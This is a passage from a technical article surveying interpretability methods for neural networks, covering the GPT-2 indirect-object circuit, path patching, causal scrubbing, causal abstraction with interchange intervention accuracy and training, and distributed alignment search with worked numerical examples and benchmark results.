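This is a much stronger claim than "layer 10 encodes the name". A probe could support the layer 10 claim by decoding "Anna" from the residual stream after that layer, even if no later component uses it. The circuit claim specifies which heads write the name, what directs their attention, and which heads the model does not need. Wang and colleagues tested the last part by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on sentences with three unrelated names, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

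The tracing also led them to a concept that someone probing for names might never have considered. The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers which name to avoid, or which position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers patched these heads' outputs from sentences that changed one or both signals:

| Name signal | Original position: logit difference | Reversed position: logit difference |
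|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal makes the model prefer the wrong name even when the name signal is correct, while reversing the name signal alone only weakens its preference for the right name. This is good evidence that the model uses the position of the repeated name, since changing how that position is encoded changes the answer in the expected way. Path patching had shown which heads to examine, but identifying the concept required activation patching with matched sentences.

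If the model works by detecting repetition, then repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that did this, as in "Anna and Ben went out. Anna had a good day. Ben gave a drink to". The model ranked the wrong name, Ben, above Anna 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the inserted sentence. When the inserted sentence mentioned Ben instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

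The circuit is not a complete account, however. A complete circuit would still behave like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that break this match, and found some whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A circuit can also keep most of the logit difference and still be missing heads. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right name, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. The role of the MLP blocks is also unexplained, though the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first layer are removed.

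### Too many routes

Every layer added to a network like G doubles the number of routes, and the number grows much faster when layers are split into neurons. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) counts about 10²⁸ routes in a 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer. Researchers therefore usually group routes. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested routes between whole heads and followed only the ones that mattered.

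Even then, path patching takes several runs for each component. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) first use a faster pruning method to rank the heads and discard those ranked as unimportant. One of their rankings uses the size of a head's weights and how much its activations differ between base and source inputs. Across four models, the largest of them Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the computation needed for path patching by 60–93%. On a task about Python documentation, pruning alone found a circuit that outperformed the one from path patching despite lacking some of its heads, so a circuit found by path patching may not be the only good one. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the result of a circuit search also varies with how researchers divide up the network, select connections and measure success.

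*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes edge attribution patching, a less compute-intensive option that extends attribution patching's gradient estimates from components to the connections between them.

The effect of patching one route can also depend on which others have been patched, just as a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. In the example, patching only the route through f₀ into f₁ adds 16 to the output. If the direct route into f₁ already has the source input, the same patch adds 20, raising the output from 19 to 39. With k routes, there are 2^(k−1) combinations of patched and unpatched other routes in which to measure each route's effect.

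Liu and colleagues offer a single number instead. They move the input gradually from a baseline to its final value and add up the product of the slopes along a route. Moving from 1 to 2 in the example, the route through f₀ into f₁ gets

∫ 2 · 6x dx = 18

where 2 is the slope of f₀ and 6x is the slope of f₁ at that point. The other routes get 9, 2 and 1, and the four contributions add up exactly to the total change of 30. Liu and colleagues also found a way to search for the strongest routes by this measure without listing them all. Their experiments cover image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so it remains to be seen how well the search works in large language models.

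### Cancelling errors and narrow inputs

Liu and colleagues studied a neuron in a digit classifier that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". They examined the 16,384 routes from the neuron to that score and found strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. A researcher who patched only the neuron might have concluded that no later part of the network used it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would call such routes unimportant as a group if they cancel on all the inputs of interest. That is reasonable for explaining the current output, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what happens if one of the routes changes.

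Errors can also cancel across examples. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that receives two random bits and always outputs the first. The correct answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same, so the model is wrong half the time. Suppose someone claims that the model uses only the second bit, and tests this by replacing the first with a random bit. The model is still wrong half the time, so comparing average losses would fully support the false claim.

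The average unexplained effect avoids this mistake because it compares the two outputs on each example before averaging. The replacement changes the output on half of the examples, as often as replacing both bits would, so the claim explains 0%. Wang and colleagues' 87% comes from comparing two averages, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that errors could cancel out in such a comparison. The unexplained effect can still be small on average but large on a few inputs, so they suggest using its maximum when rare failures matter.

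The result also holds only for the chosen inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing the head's state with its state from a prompt containing a different number left it at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognise that a number is present, and every source prompt in the second experiment also contained a number. The researchers regard this dependence on inputs as an advantage, because they can choose inputs that isolate the effect of one number rather than another, but a head that is unimportant for that question may still matter for a broader one.

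A low unexplained effect shows only that the chosen routes are sufficient. If the output depends on a majority vote among five identical heads, any three of them explain 100% of the effect, even though the network uses all five. Backup heads cause the same problem.

### Testing what each part computes

Path patching can show that a route matters without showing what information travels along it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that tests both. The researcher draws a graph of the proposed computation, matches its nodes to parts of the network, and labels each node with what the matching part computes, such as "whether the first number is greater than 3". If that label is right, the part's activations on an input beginning with 5 should be interchangeable with its activations on an input beginning with 8. The method makes all such replacements together, working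 back from the output, and replaces the activations of everything the hypothesis leaves out with those from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers proposed that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding detail to a hypothesis permits more replacements, which gives it more chances to fail. The network kept 88% of its performance when the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified both.

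*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* also studied induction heads, using text selected so that induction was likely to help. The simplest explanation recovered only 35% of the loss that the heads accounted for, while a refined version recovered 86%. The refined version added matches over three tokens and first-layer heads that pass on another copy of the current token, which were similar to the additions in the path-patching study.

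Such a score is hard to interpret. In a comment on the method, one of its developers later admitted to being confused about what scores like 20% or 50% mean. The developer proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they added an extra mention of Anna.

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, because it allows the same replacements for both. A vague hypothesis can also pass easily, because the method makes only replacements that should leave performance unchanged if the hypothesis is true. For example, the hypothesis that every part of the network carries the entire input allows no state to be replaced with a different one, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

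## Causal abstraction: comparing a network with a stated algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should make no difference, but causal abstraction also makes replacements that should change the output. The researcher has to predict the new output exactly, using a small algorithm written in advance, called the high-level causal model. The researcher copies a state from a source run into a base run of the network, makes the matching replacement in the algorithm, and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

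Causal abstraction uses ordinary activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. In most patching studies, any large change in the logit difference is evidence that the patched component matters. In causal abstraction, a large change is evidence against the hypothesis if the network's new answer differs from the one the stated algorithm predicts.

### The adder

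The simplest example is the three-digit adder from 2021. With its inputs called x, y and z, the hypothesis that it adds in two steps is this algorithm:

S = x + y

output = S + z

For the base (1, 2, 3) the output is 6, and for the source (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If some site in the network plays the role of S, copying its state from the source run into the base run must change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Neither run produces 12 on its own, so an output of 12 means the patch had an effect and didn't just reproduce the source's output.

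The unit that held x + y failed this test because copying it left the output at 6. Copying the unit that held the total would change the output to 15, so the hypothesis is false for that unit too.

An output of 12 is weaker support than it looks, because each number in the source is exactly 3 higher than in the base. A site that held y + z would also give 12, since 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which avoids this problem:

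| What the copied site contributes to the output | Output, base (1, 2, 3) | Output, base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

With the second base, only a site that contributes x + y gives 14. One exchange could still match by chance, so the hypothesis has to hold for many pairs.

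A probe could not distinguish the top row from the row for x + y, because a site that the rest of the network does not use can still encode x + y perfectly.

A match on every pair shows that the rest of the network depends on that site only through the sum of x and y, but the network may not have added them there yet. Suppose one unit holds x, another holds y, and the output layer adds everything at the end. Copying both units together also gives 14.

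### The matching condition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. The adding algorithm's five variables are x, y, z, S and the output. A neural network is also a causal model, whose variables are its neurons and whose mechanisms come from its weights and activation functions. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value.

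An alignment connects the two models and has two parts:

- Π assigns a group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm. The groups do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to none.
- π translates the activations of each group into a value of the corresponding variable.

Let τ be the translation of all the groups at once, and let ω turn an intervention on the neurons into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

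τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where Solve(Lᵢ) is the list of all the network's values after intervention i. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

With interchange interventions, π maps the state a site has on an input to the value the variable has on that input, so nobody has to write π by hand for the hidden neurons. This fails if two inputs give the same state but different values. For example, a unit that holds only x has the same state on (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 3), but S is 3 for the first and 6 for the second, so no abstraction can match that unit to S. An exact abstraction therefore requires that some function of the state, not necessarily a linear one, can decode the concept.

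Geiger and colleagues built a small network, with weights set by hand, for which the condition holds exactly. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The researchers aligned four units of the network's first hidden layer with the check on the first pair and the other four with the check on the second pair. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each check. The network and the algorithm gave the same output for all of these exchanges.

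When they instead trained a network on the same task, its weights did not show whether it used this algorithm. A trained network may spread several variables across the same neurons, in which case dividing the neurons into groups cannot separate the variables. Distributed alignment search learns to rotate the network's state so that they can be separated.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers need to measure how close the match is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces both exact and approximate versions of the definition to general work on causal models between 2017 and 2023. For an approximate abstraction, the researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the two results, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarise the similarities.

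The usual choice is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of exchanges on which the outputs agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b; site ← s) = H(b; V ← s)]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a source input s. N(b; site ← s) is the network's answer on b when the site's state is copied from the run on s, and H(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's answer on b when the value of the variable V is copied from the run on s. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

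Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show that a network can have perfect accuracy but imperfect IIA. Their network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1

The network answers all four inputs correctly. The hypothesis is that h₁ represents p and h₂ represents q. Copying h₁ from the source (true, false) into the base (false, true) corresponds to making p true in the algorithm. Since q is already true, the algorithm predicts "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5. The total is 0.95, so the network answers "false". The network relies on the small amount of q in h₁ and the small amount of p in h₂. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, there are 32 possible exchanges, of which 6 fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

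That number is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm predicts "false" for 24 of the 32 exchanges, and a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. This network is right on only 2 of the 8 exchanges where the algorithm predicts "true". An IIA, like a probe's accuracy, needs a baseline, and it helps to report results separately for the exchanges that should change the answer.

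An average can also hide rare failures. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues mention taking the largest error over all interventions instead. They suggest that, for safety reasons, an explanation may need to be perfectly faithful on some inputs but not on others.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that IIA compares only outputs, not the algorithm's other variables, its mechanisms or the connections between them. A network can therefore have a high IIA for one variable and still compute other steps differently from the algorithm. The matching condition is stricter because it compares every aligned variable.

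IIA also depends on which variable is tested. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) measured IIA for the IOI algorithm that Wang and colleagues had proposed for GPT-2. IIA was 0.995 for the algorithm's output variable, aligned with the name mover heads, but 0.645 for the intermediate variable, aligned with the S-inhibition heads that feed the name movers. The name movers write the answer almost directly to the logits, so copying their outputs comes close to copying the answer. The intermediate variable is therefore a harder test of whether GPT-2 follows the algorithm. Its IIA rose to 0.930 after extra training designed to concentrate the circuit.

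### An experiment on language inference

Geiger and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on networks trained to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their dataset, MQNLI, comes from an algorithm that works up from phrases to sentences, which gave them a natural hypothesis about how the networks might solve the task. The algorithm first determines how matching phrases relate, for example that "stale bread" is narrower than "bread". It then combines these relations with words such as "every", "some" and "not".

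A simplified exchange shows what the hypothesis predicts:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Some baker eats stale bread | Some baker eats bread | Entailment |
| Source | No child buys bread | No child buys stale bread | Entailment |

The first sentence has the narrower noun phrase in the base and the broader one in the source. If we copy only the source's noun-phrase relation into the base, the algorithm has to process a case like "Some baker eats bread" followed by "Some baker eats stale bread". Someone who eats bread need not eat stale bread, so the predicted answer is "neither". As with the adder, this prediction differs from the answers in both original runs.

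The two networks were a fine-tuned BERT, which answered 88.5% of the test examples correctly, and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, which answered 46.3% correctly. The researchers took 1,000 examples and paired each one as a base with every example as a source, giving a million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest subset of examples within which every exchange gave the predicted answer. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on such a subset, even if it is not on other examples.

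BERT matched parts of the algorithm, and the LSTM showed no such structure. This is some evidence that BERT performs better because it processes phrases roughly as the algorithm does, though comparing only two networks can't establish the reason.

The researchers also ran probes on the same networks. The probes found the relation between noun phrases at almost every location, but the exchanges had the predicted effect on the answer at only a few. Both methods were applied to the same concept, network and candidate locations, so this comparison is fairer to probes than the one in Chameleon-7B, where the probe and the intervention had different targets. A researcher who took probe accuracy as evidence of use would have concluded that BERT uses the relation at nearly every location.

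The partial match supports only the claim that, for these examples and at this location, BERT's answer depends on the noun-phrase relation as the algorithm predicts. It doesn't show that BERT solves the task with this algorithm. Choosing the largest consistent subset after seeing the results also biases the test towards the hypothesis. Even if a location had no effect on the answer, examples that share the same relation would form a consistent subset, because the algorithm predicts no change when they exchange it. A large subset is therefore good evidence only if it contains many exchanges that should change the answer.

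### Choosing what to test

A failed match might mean that the network does not use the concept, or that the researcher looked in the wrong place. The Stanford AI Lab post describes the number of possible alignments in a large network as astronomical, because any set of neurons could correspond to any variable in the algorithm. It recommends using probes to shortlist locations, but this does little to narrow the search when the probe succeeds at almost every location, as it did in BERT.

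The researcher also has to supply the algorithm. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) treats this as a central feature of causal abstraction, in which someone proposes a structure and then either tests it with experiments or imposes it through training. If nobody has thought of the algorithm a network uses, low IIAs will show only that the proposed algorithms are wrong.

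The right algorithm may also be surprising. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied the method to how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, which repeat in a fixed order as weekdays do. The paper concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition. An obvious guess would have been that it moves around a circle, since some language models arrange the days of the week in one.

### One definition for several methods

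The 2025 paper argues that most interpretability methods are special cases of causal abstraction, each with its own high-level model. Many of these models have only three variables:

| Method | High-level model | What an exact match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | The input affects a state, which affects the output | The input's whole effect passes through that state |
| Concept erasure | The input and an on/off switch for erasure affect the output | Erasure causes the predicted failure and changes nothing else |
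| Circuit analysis | The input and a switch that cuts all other connections affect the output | The circuit is enough for the behaviour |
| Causal scrubbing | The input and a switch for the replacements affect the output | The replacements leave the output unchanged |

When a state mediates the input's effect on the output, the indirect effect through that state equals the total effect for every possible change to the input. The high-level model then needs no direct arrow from input to output. Path patching takes more than one step because it gives a receiving component the value it would have had under an earlier exchange. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention.

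When the methods are written this way, the model for concept erasure has a variable for whether the concept has been erased, but none for the concept itself. For grammatical number, it has no values for "singular" and "plural", so it can't predict that changing plural to singular will turn "are" into "is". As the paper notes, deletion studies test whether a network uses a concept, not how. Causal scrubbing starts from a detailed algorithm but never intervenes on it, so it never predicts a changed output.

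A researcher can use a linear probe to propose an alignment. The probe's weights define a direction, or several directions for a concept with many values, and the researcher can test the alignment by exchanging the part of the state that lies along them.

The paper also distinguishes explaining a network from controlling it. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the network's state to push the output one way. If part of the state has the same value on every possible input, steering along it might still change the output a great deal. An interchange intervention there would have no effect, because every source supplies the value that the base already has. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that part of its state to tell inputs apart.

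I think the main benefit of the common definition is that researchers must say which variables a claim involves. The definition does not strengthen the evidence from any of the methods. It also sets very few limits on the alignment map, and if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm can match almost any network.

### Training a network to match an algorithm

If the researcher is free to change the network, another option is to train it until it matches. Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) in 2022. At each step, the procedure makes an exchange in the network and the same exchange in the algorithm, then adjusts the network's weights so that its output moves towards the algorithm's:

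IIT loss = Σ Loss(H(b; V ← s), N(b; site ← s))

The gradient flows back through both the base run and the source run, so it trains the layers that write the concept into the site as well as the layers that read it from there. If the loss reaches zero for every pair, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. The converse is false, because a network can give the right answer to every exchange and still have some loss. In the "p and q" network, one training step raised IIA from 81.25% to 100%. The exchange that had fallen short, with a total of 0.95 against a threshold of 1, now has a total of 1.08 against a threshold of 0.95.

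Their experiments also compared training a network to use a variable with training it to make the variable decodable. In one task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 means bottom left, and 7 to 9 means bottom right. The test set puts digits in positions where they never appeared in training. The algorithm has one variable for each digit, and the researchers aligned each variable with the matching quarter of an early layer.

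| Training | Test accuracy (%) | IIA, training data (%) | IIA, test data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Standard, plus linear probes for the digits | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| IIT, exchanges within one position | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| IIT, exchanges between positions too | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| Standard, with image quarters swapped | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |

In the second row, the researchers trained a linear probe on each quarter and used the probe's error to update the network's weights too. This trained the network to make the digits decodable, but IIA barely changed. The same kind of training did help on a different task, in which a network follows commands to reach an object on a grid. It raised the share of exchanges that produced exactly the predicted action sequence from 44% to 68% on commands with new colour combinations, but the share stayed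 at zero on movements in a new direction. So training a network to make a concept decodable can make it use the concept more, but does not reliably do so.

The table also shows that IIT's success on new digit positions depended on exchanges that mixed positions. Without them, test accuracy was 0.09%. Simply swapping quarters of the input images, which also puts digits in new positions, gave 90.90% accuracy. Most of the improvement may therefore come from seeing digits in more positions rather than from matching the algorithm internally.

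On MQNLI, BERT trained on additional recombined sentences answered perfectly, but its IIA was very low. BERT trained with IIT reached nearly 100% on both accuracy and IIA when the researchers aligned the variable with layer 6 or later. The two networks would look the same if judged only by their answers, but the algorithm predicts the effects of changing a network's internal state only for the one trained with IIT.

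The choice of alignment still matters when training imposes it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which used IIT to train glucose predictors for people with type 1 diabetes, warns that different alignments can give different results. According to *InterpBench* (2024), components with no counterpart in the algorithm may still affect the output after IIT, even when all the aligned components behave correctly. The paper's stricter version of IIT penalizes the network when changing one of those components changes the answer.

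We can learn little about how ordinary networks work from a network trained this way. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no state-of-the-art model had a loss or architecture designed around interpretability. These specially trained networks are still useful for checking other methods, because the researcher knows in advance which components carry which variables. *InterpBench* provides a collection of them for that purpose.

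## Distributed alignment search: learning which part of a state holds a concept

Interchange intervention training keeps the alignment fixed and changes the network. To study an existing network, a researcher has to keep the network fixed and search for the alignment. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. Earlier searches tried one group of neurons after another and assumed that each variable of the algorithm had its own group. DAS drops that assumption and uses gradient descent instead of trial and error.

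### Two concepts in the same two neurons

Exchanging whole neurons can fail even in a network with only two of them. Geiger and colleagues constructed one that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the state (h₁, h₂) is the input (p, q) rotated by 20°. The network gives the correct answer for all four inputs. Suppose h₁ represents p and h₂ represents q. Copying p from the source (true, true) into the base (false, true) should then change the answer to "true".

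| Run | State (h₁, h₂) | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: p false, q true | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| Source: p true, q true | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |
| Base with the source's h₁ | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | false |
| Base with p exchanged after rotating | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

Copying h₁ fails because p also contributes 0.34 to h₂, and that part stays behind. The last row avoids this by first turning both states back by 20°:

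y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), for which the network outputs "true". If the source is (true, false) instead, exchanging y₁ also produces "true", although neither run does so on its own. Of the 32 possible exchanges, 2 fail when whole neurons are exchanged, and none fail when rotated coordinates are exchanged.

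### Training the rotation

In a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance, and the state may have thousands of entries. DAS learns the rotation as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a site in the network and a number k.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying a state by R changes its coordinates but preserves lengths and angles.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both states at the site.
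4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated state with the source's, then rotate back.
5. Let the network finish its run from the new state, and make the matching exchange in the algorithm.
6. Adjust R to raise the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer.
7. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The network's own weights never change. If r₁ to rₖ are the first k rows of R, and h_b and h_s are the base and source states, the state after the exchange is

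h′ = h_b + Σ (rᵢ · h_s − rᵢ · h_b) rᵢ

so everything in the base state outside those k directions stays as it was. If k equals the length of the state, this is ordinary whole-state patching.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on the task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They trained a small network on the task and looked for the intermediate check on each pair. With 16 neurons in a layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached at most 0.60, and replacing the learned rotation with the closest assignment of whole neurons gave 0.73. Chance is about 0.50. These scores come from the input pairs used for training, which favours the method with more parameters to fit.

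### A relation or its ingredients

Even a perfect IIA does not establish what the subspace contains. In their other experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a BERT model trained to judge pairs such as "The people are not playing sitars" and "The people are not playing instruments". The sentences differ in one word, and the algorithm has a variable for whether the first sentence's word entails the second's. DAS found a subspace for that variable at layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00.

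The researchers then froze this rotation and trained another inside the subspace to look for the identity of a single word. Its IIA was 0.97 to 0.98, so BERT seems to hold the two words side by side at layer 9 and may compare them only later. The adder raised the same problem, because exchanging the units for x and y together has the same effect as exchanging their sum. In the network for matching pairs, the search for a single object inside the subspace scored 0.51, so that network does seem to store whether the pair matches. Researchers should run this test before reporting that a network has computed a relation at some layer.

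### Boundless DAS and the price task

DAS leaves k to the researcher. For a state with 1,024 entries, that could mean up to 1,024 separate searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made k trainable and called the result Boundless DAS. Instead of exchanging a coordinate entirely or not at all, it mixes the two states. For one variable, leaving out a factor for the lower boundary, the weight on the source for coordinate i is

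mᵢ = sigmoid((b − i) / β)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, b is the trainable boundary, and β controls how sharp the boundary is. With b = 2.5 and β = 1, the first four coordinates take 82%, 62%, 38% and 18% of their value from the source. Lowering β to 0.1 changes these to about 100%, 99%, 1% and 0%. Training lowers β gradually, so gradient descent can move the boundary early on and the final exchange is nearly all-or-nothing.

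Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount was between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and searched Alpaca for each algorithm's variables.

| Variable in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
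|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Two variables, one for each limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits, as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The top two are compatible, since the algorithm with two variables also checks the lower limit. When a search succeeded, each variable took up only 5–10% of the state.

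Because a rotation of a 4,096-entry state has 16.8 million parameters, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the fit carried over to new conditions. A rotation trained on one pair of limits had an IIA of 0.94 on that pair and 0.95 on a different pair. IIA was still 0.83 when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". They then ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. Its IIA reached at most 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero under the changed conditions. The transfer tests are therefore the best evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with each limit.

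The case against the other two algorithms is weaker because the search covered only the tokens from the amount onwards. The limits come earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca could represent the interval at those tokens and read it from there.

### What a probe and DAS learn from

A linear probe and DAS with k = 1 both produce one direction in the space of states, and both can do so by minimising a cross-entropy loss. They differ in which probability the loss contains:

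probe loss = −Σ log q(label | w · h + b)

DAS loss = −Σ log p(predicted answer | base run with the exchanged state)

The probability q comes from the probe, so nothing after the site affects the result. DAS takes p from the network, so every training step has to run the later layers and backpropagate through them. This makes DAS slower, but it also means the updates to R depend on which directions those layers use.

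In the toy network for "the keys" and "the key", the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 4 times the second entry of the state, while the number probe puts most of its weight on the first. Exchanging the two states along the probe's direction gives "the keys" exactly the probe score of "the key", but the logit difference falls only from 3.6 to 0.7, so "are" still has the higher logit. Exchanging along the second entry brings the difference to −4.0, the value for "the key". DAS would therefore move away from the probe's direction during training, though it could also overshoot, since a direction tilted slightly towards the first entry takes the difference to −5.7, past the value for "the key".

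Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, reported a similar gap in a forum post on gender in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. A direction trained to make patching succeed worked on new kinds of sentences and even in French, whereas ordinary probe directions failed. A method that looks for the direction whose deletion most impairs a linear classifier did almost as well, without using the model's output. Fabien later became less enthusiastic because the patching-based method worked much less well on ordinary text with the pronouns and names swapped, and deleting the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks.

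### Benchmarks of probes and DAS

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared methods on 29 grammatical tasks with Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base might be "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Every method supplied a single direction, and the researchers exchanged the two states along it. They then measured

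log odds-ratio = log (odds of the source's answer after the exchange / odds before it)

where the odds are the probability of the source's answer divided by that of the base's. For each layer they took the position in the sentence with the largest average effect, and then they averaged over layers. In Pythia-1B, the result was 3.66 for a linear probe and 10.74 for DAS. The exchange multiplied the odds by about 39 with the probe's direction and by about 46,000 with the one from DAS.

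Much of that advantage may come from the method's flexibility. Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by replacing the two right answers with arbitrary words. In the control version of the example, DAS has to make the model output "dog" instead of "is" and "give" instead of "are". No grammatical mechanism links the subject's number to those words, yet DAS often found a direction that produced them. With the effect on the control task subtracted, DAS scored 3.34 and the probe scored 4.24. DAS was ahead only in the two smallest models and, narrowly, in the third.

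The subtraction penalizes DAS harshly compared with a probe, which can't learn to produce "dog" because it never has access to the model's output. DAS also learns the direction for "dog" and "give" in separate training, so the existence of that direction doesn't prove that the one for "is" and "are" is equally arbitrary. But the control does show that a large effect isn't proof that the network normally uses the direction. In the two tasks where the researchers compared them in detail, DAS and the probe largely agreed on where in the sentence the effect was strongest.

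CausalGym asks only whether an exchange changes the answer. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, added the demand that it change nothing else. Suppose the base is about Paris and the source about Tokyo, and a researcher exchanges the subspace for "continent". The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark scores the two requirements separately and averages them:

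Cause = share of exchanges that change the target attribute to the source's value

Iso = share of exchanges that leave another attribute at the base's value

score = (Cause + Iso) / 2

If the two entities differ in every attribute, copying the whole state should change all of them, so it can score at most 50%. Leaving the state unchanged also scores at most 50%.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They used an adversarial probe, which searches for the subspace whose removal most impairs a linear classifier, as the successful method in Fabien's test does.

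| Benchmark and model | Measure | Probe | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym, Pythia-1B | Log odds-ratio | 3.66 | 10.74 |
| CausalGym, Pythia-1B | Same, minus the control task | 4.24 | 3.34 |
| CausalGym, Pythia-6.9B | Log odds-ratio | 3.42 | 9.95 |
| CausalGym, Pythia-6.9B | Same, minus the control task | 3.79 | 2.48 |
| RAVEL, Llama 2 7B | Score on new entities (%) | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| RAVEL, Llama 2 7B | Score on new prompts (%) | 50.9 | 57.3 |

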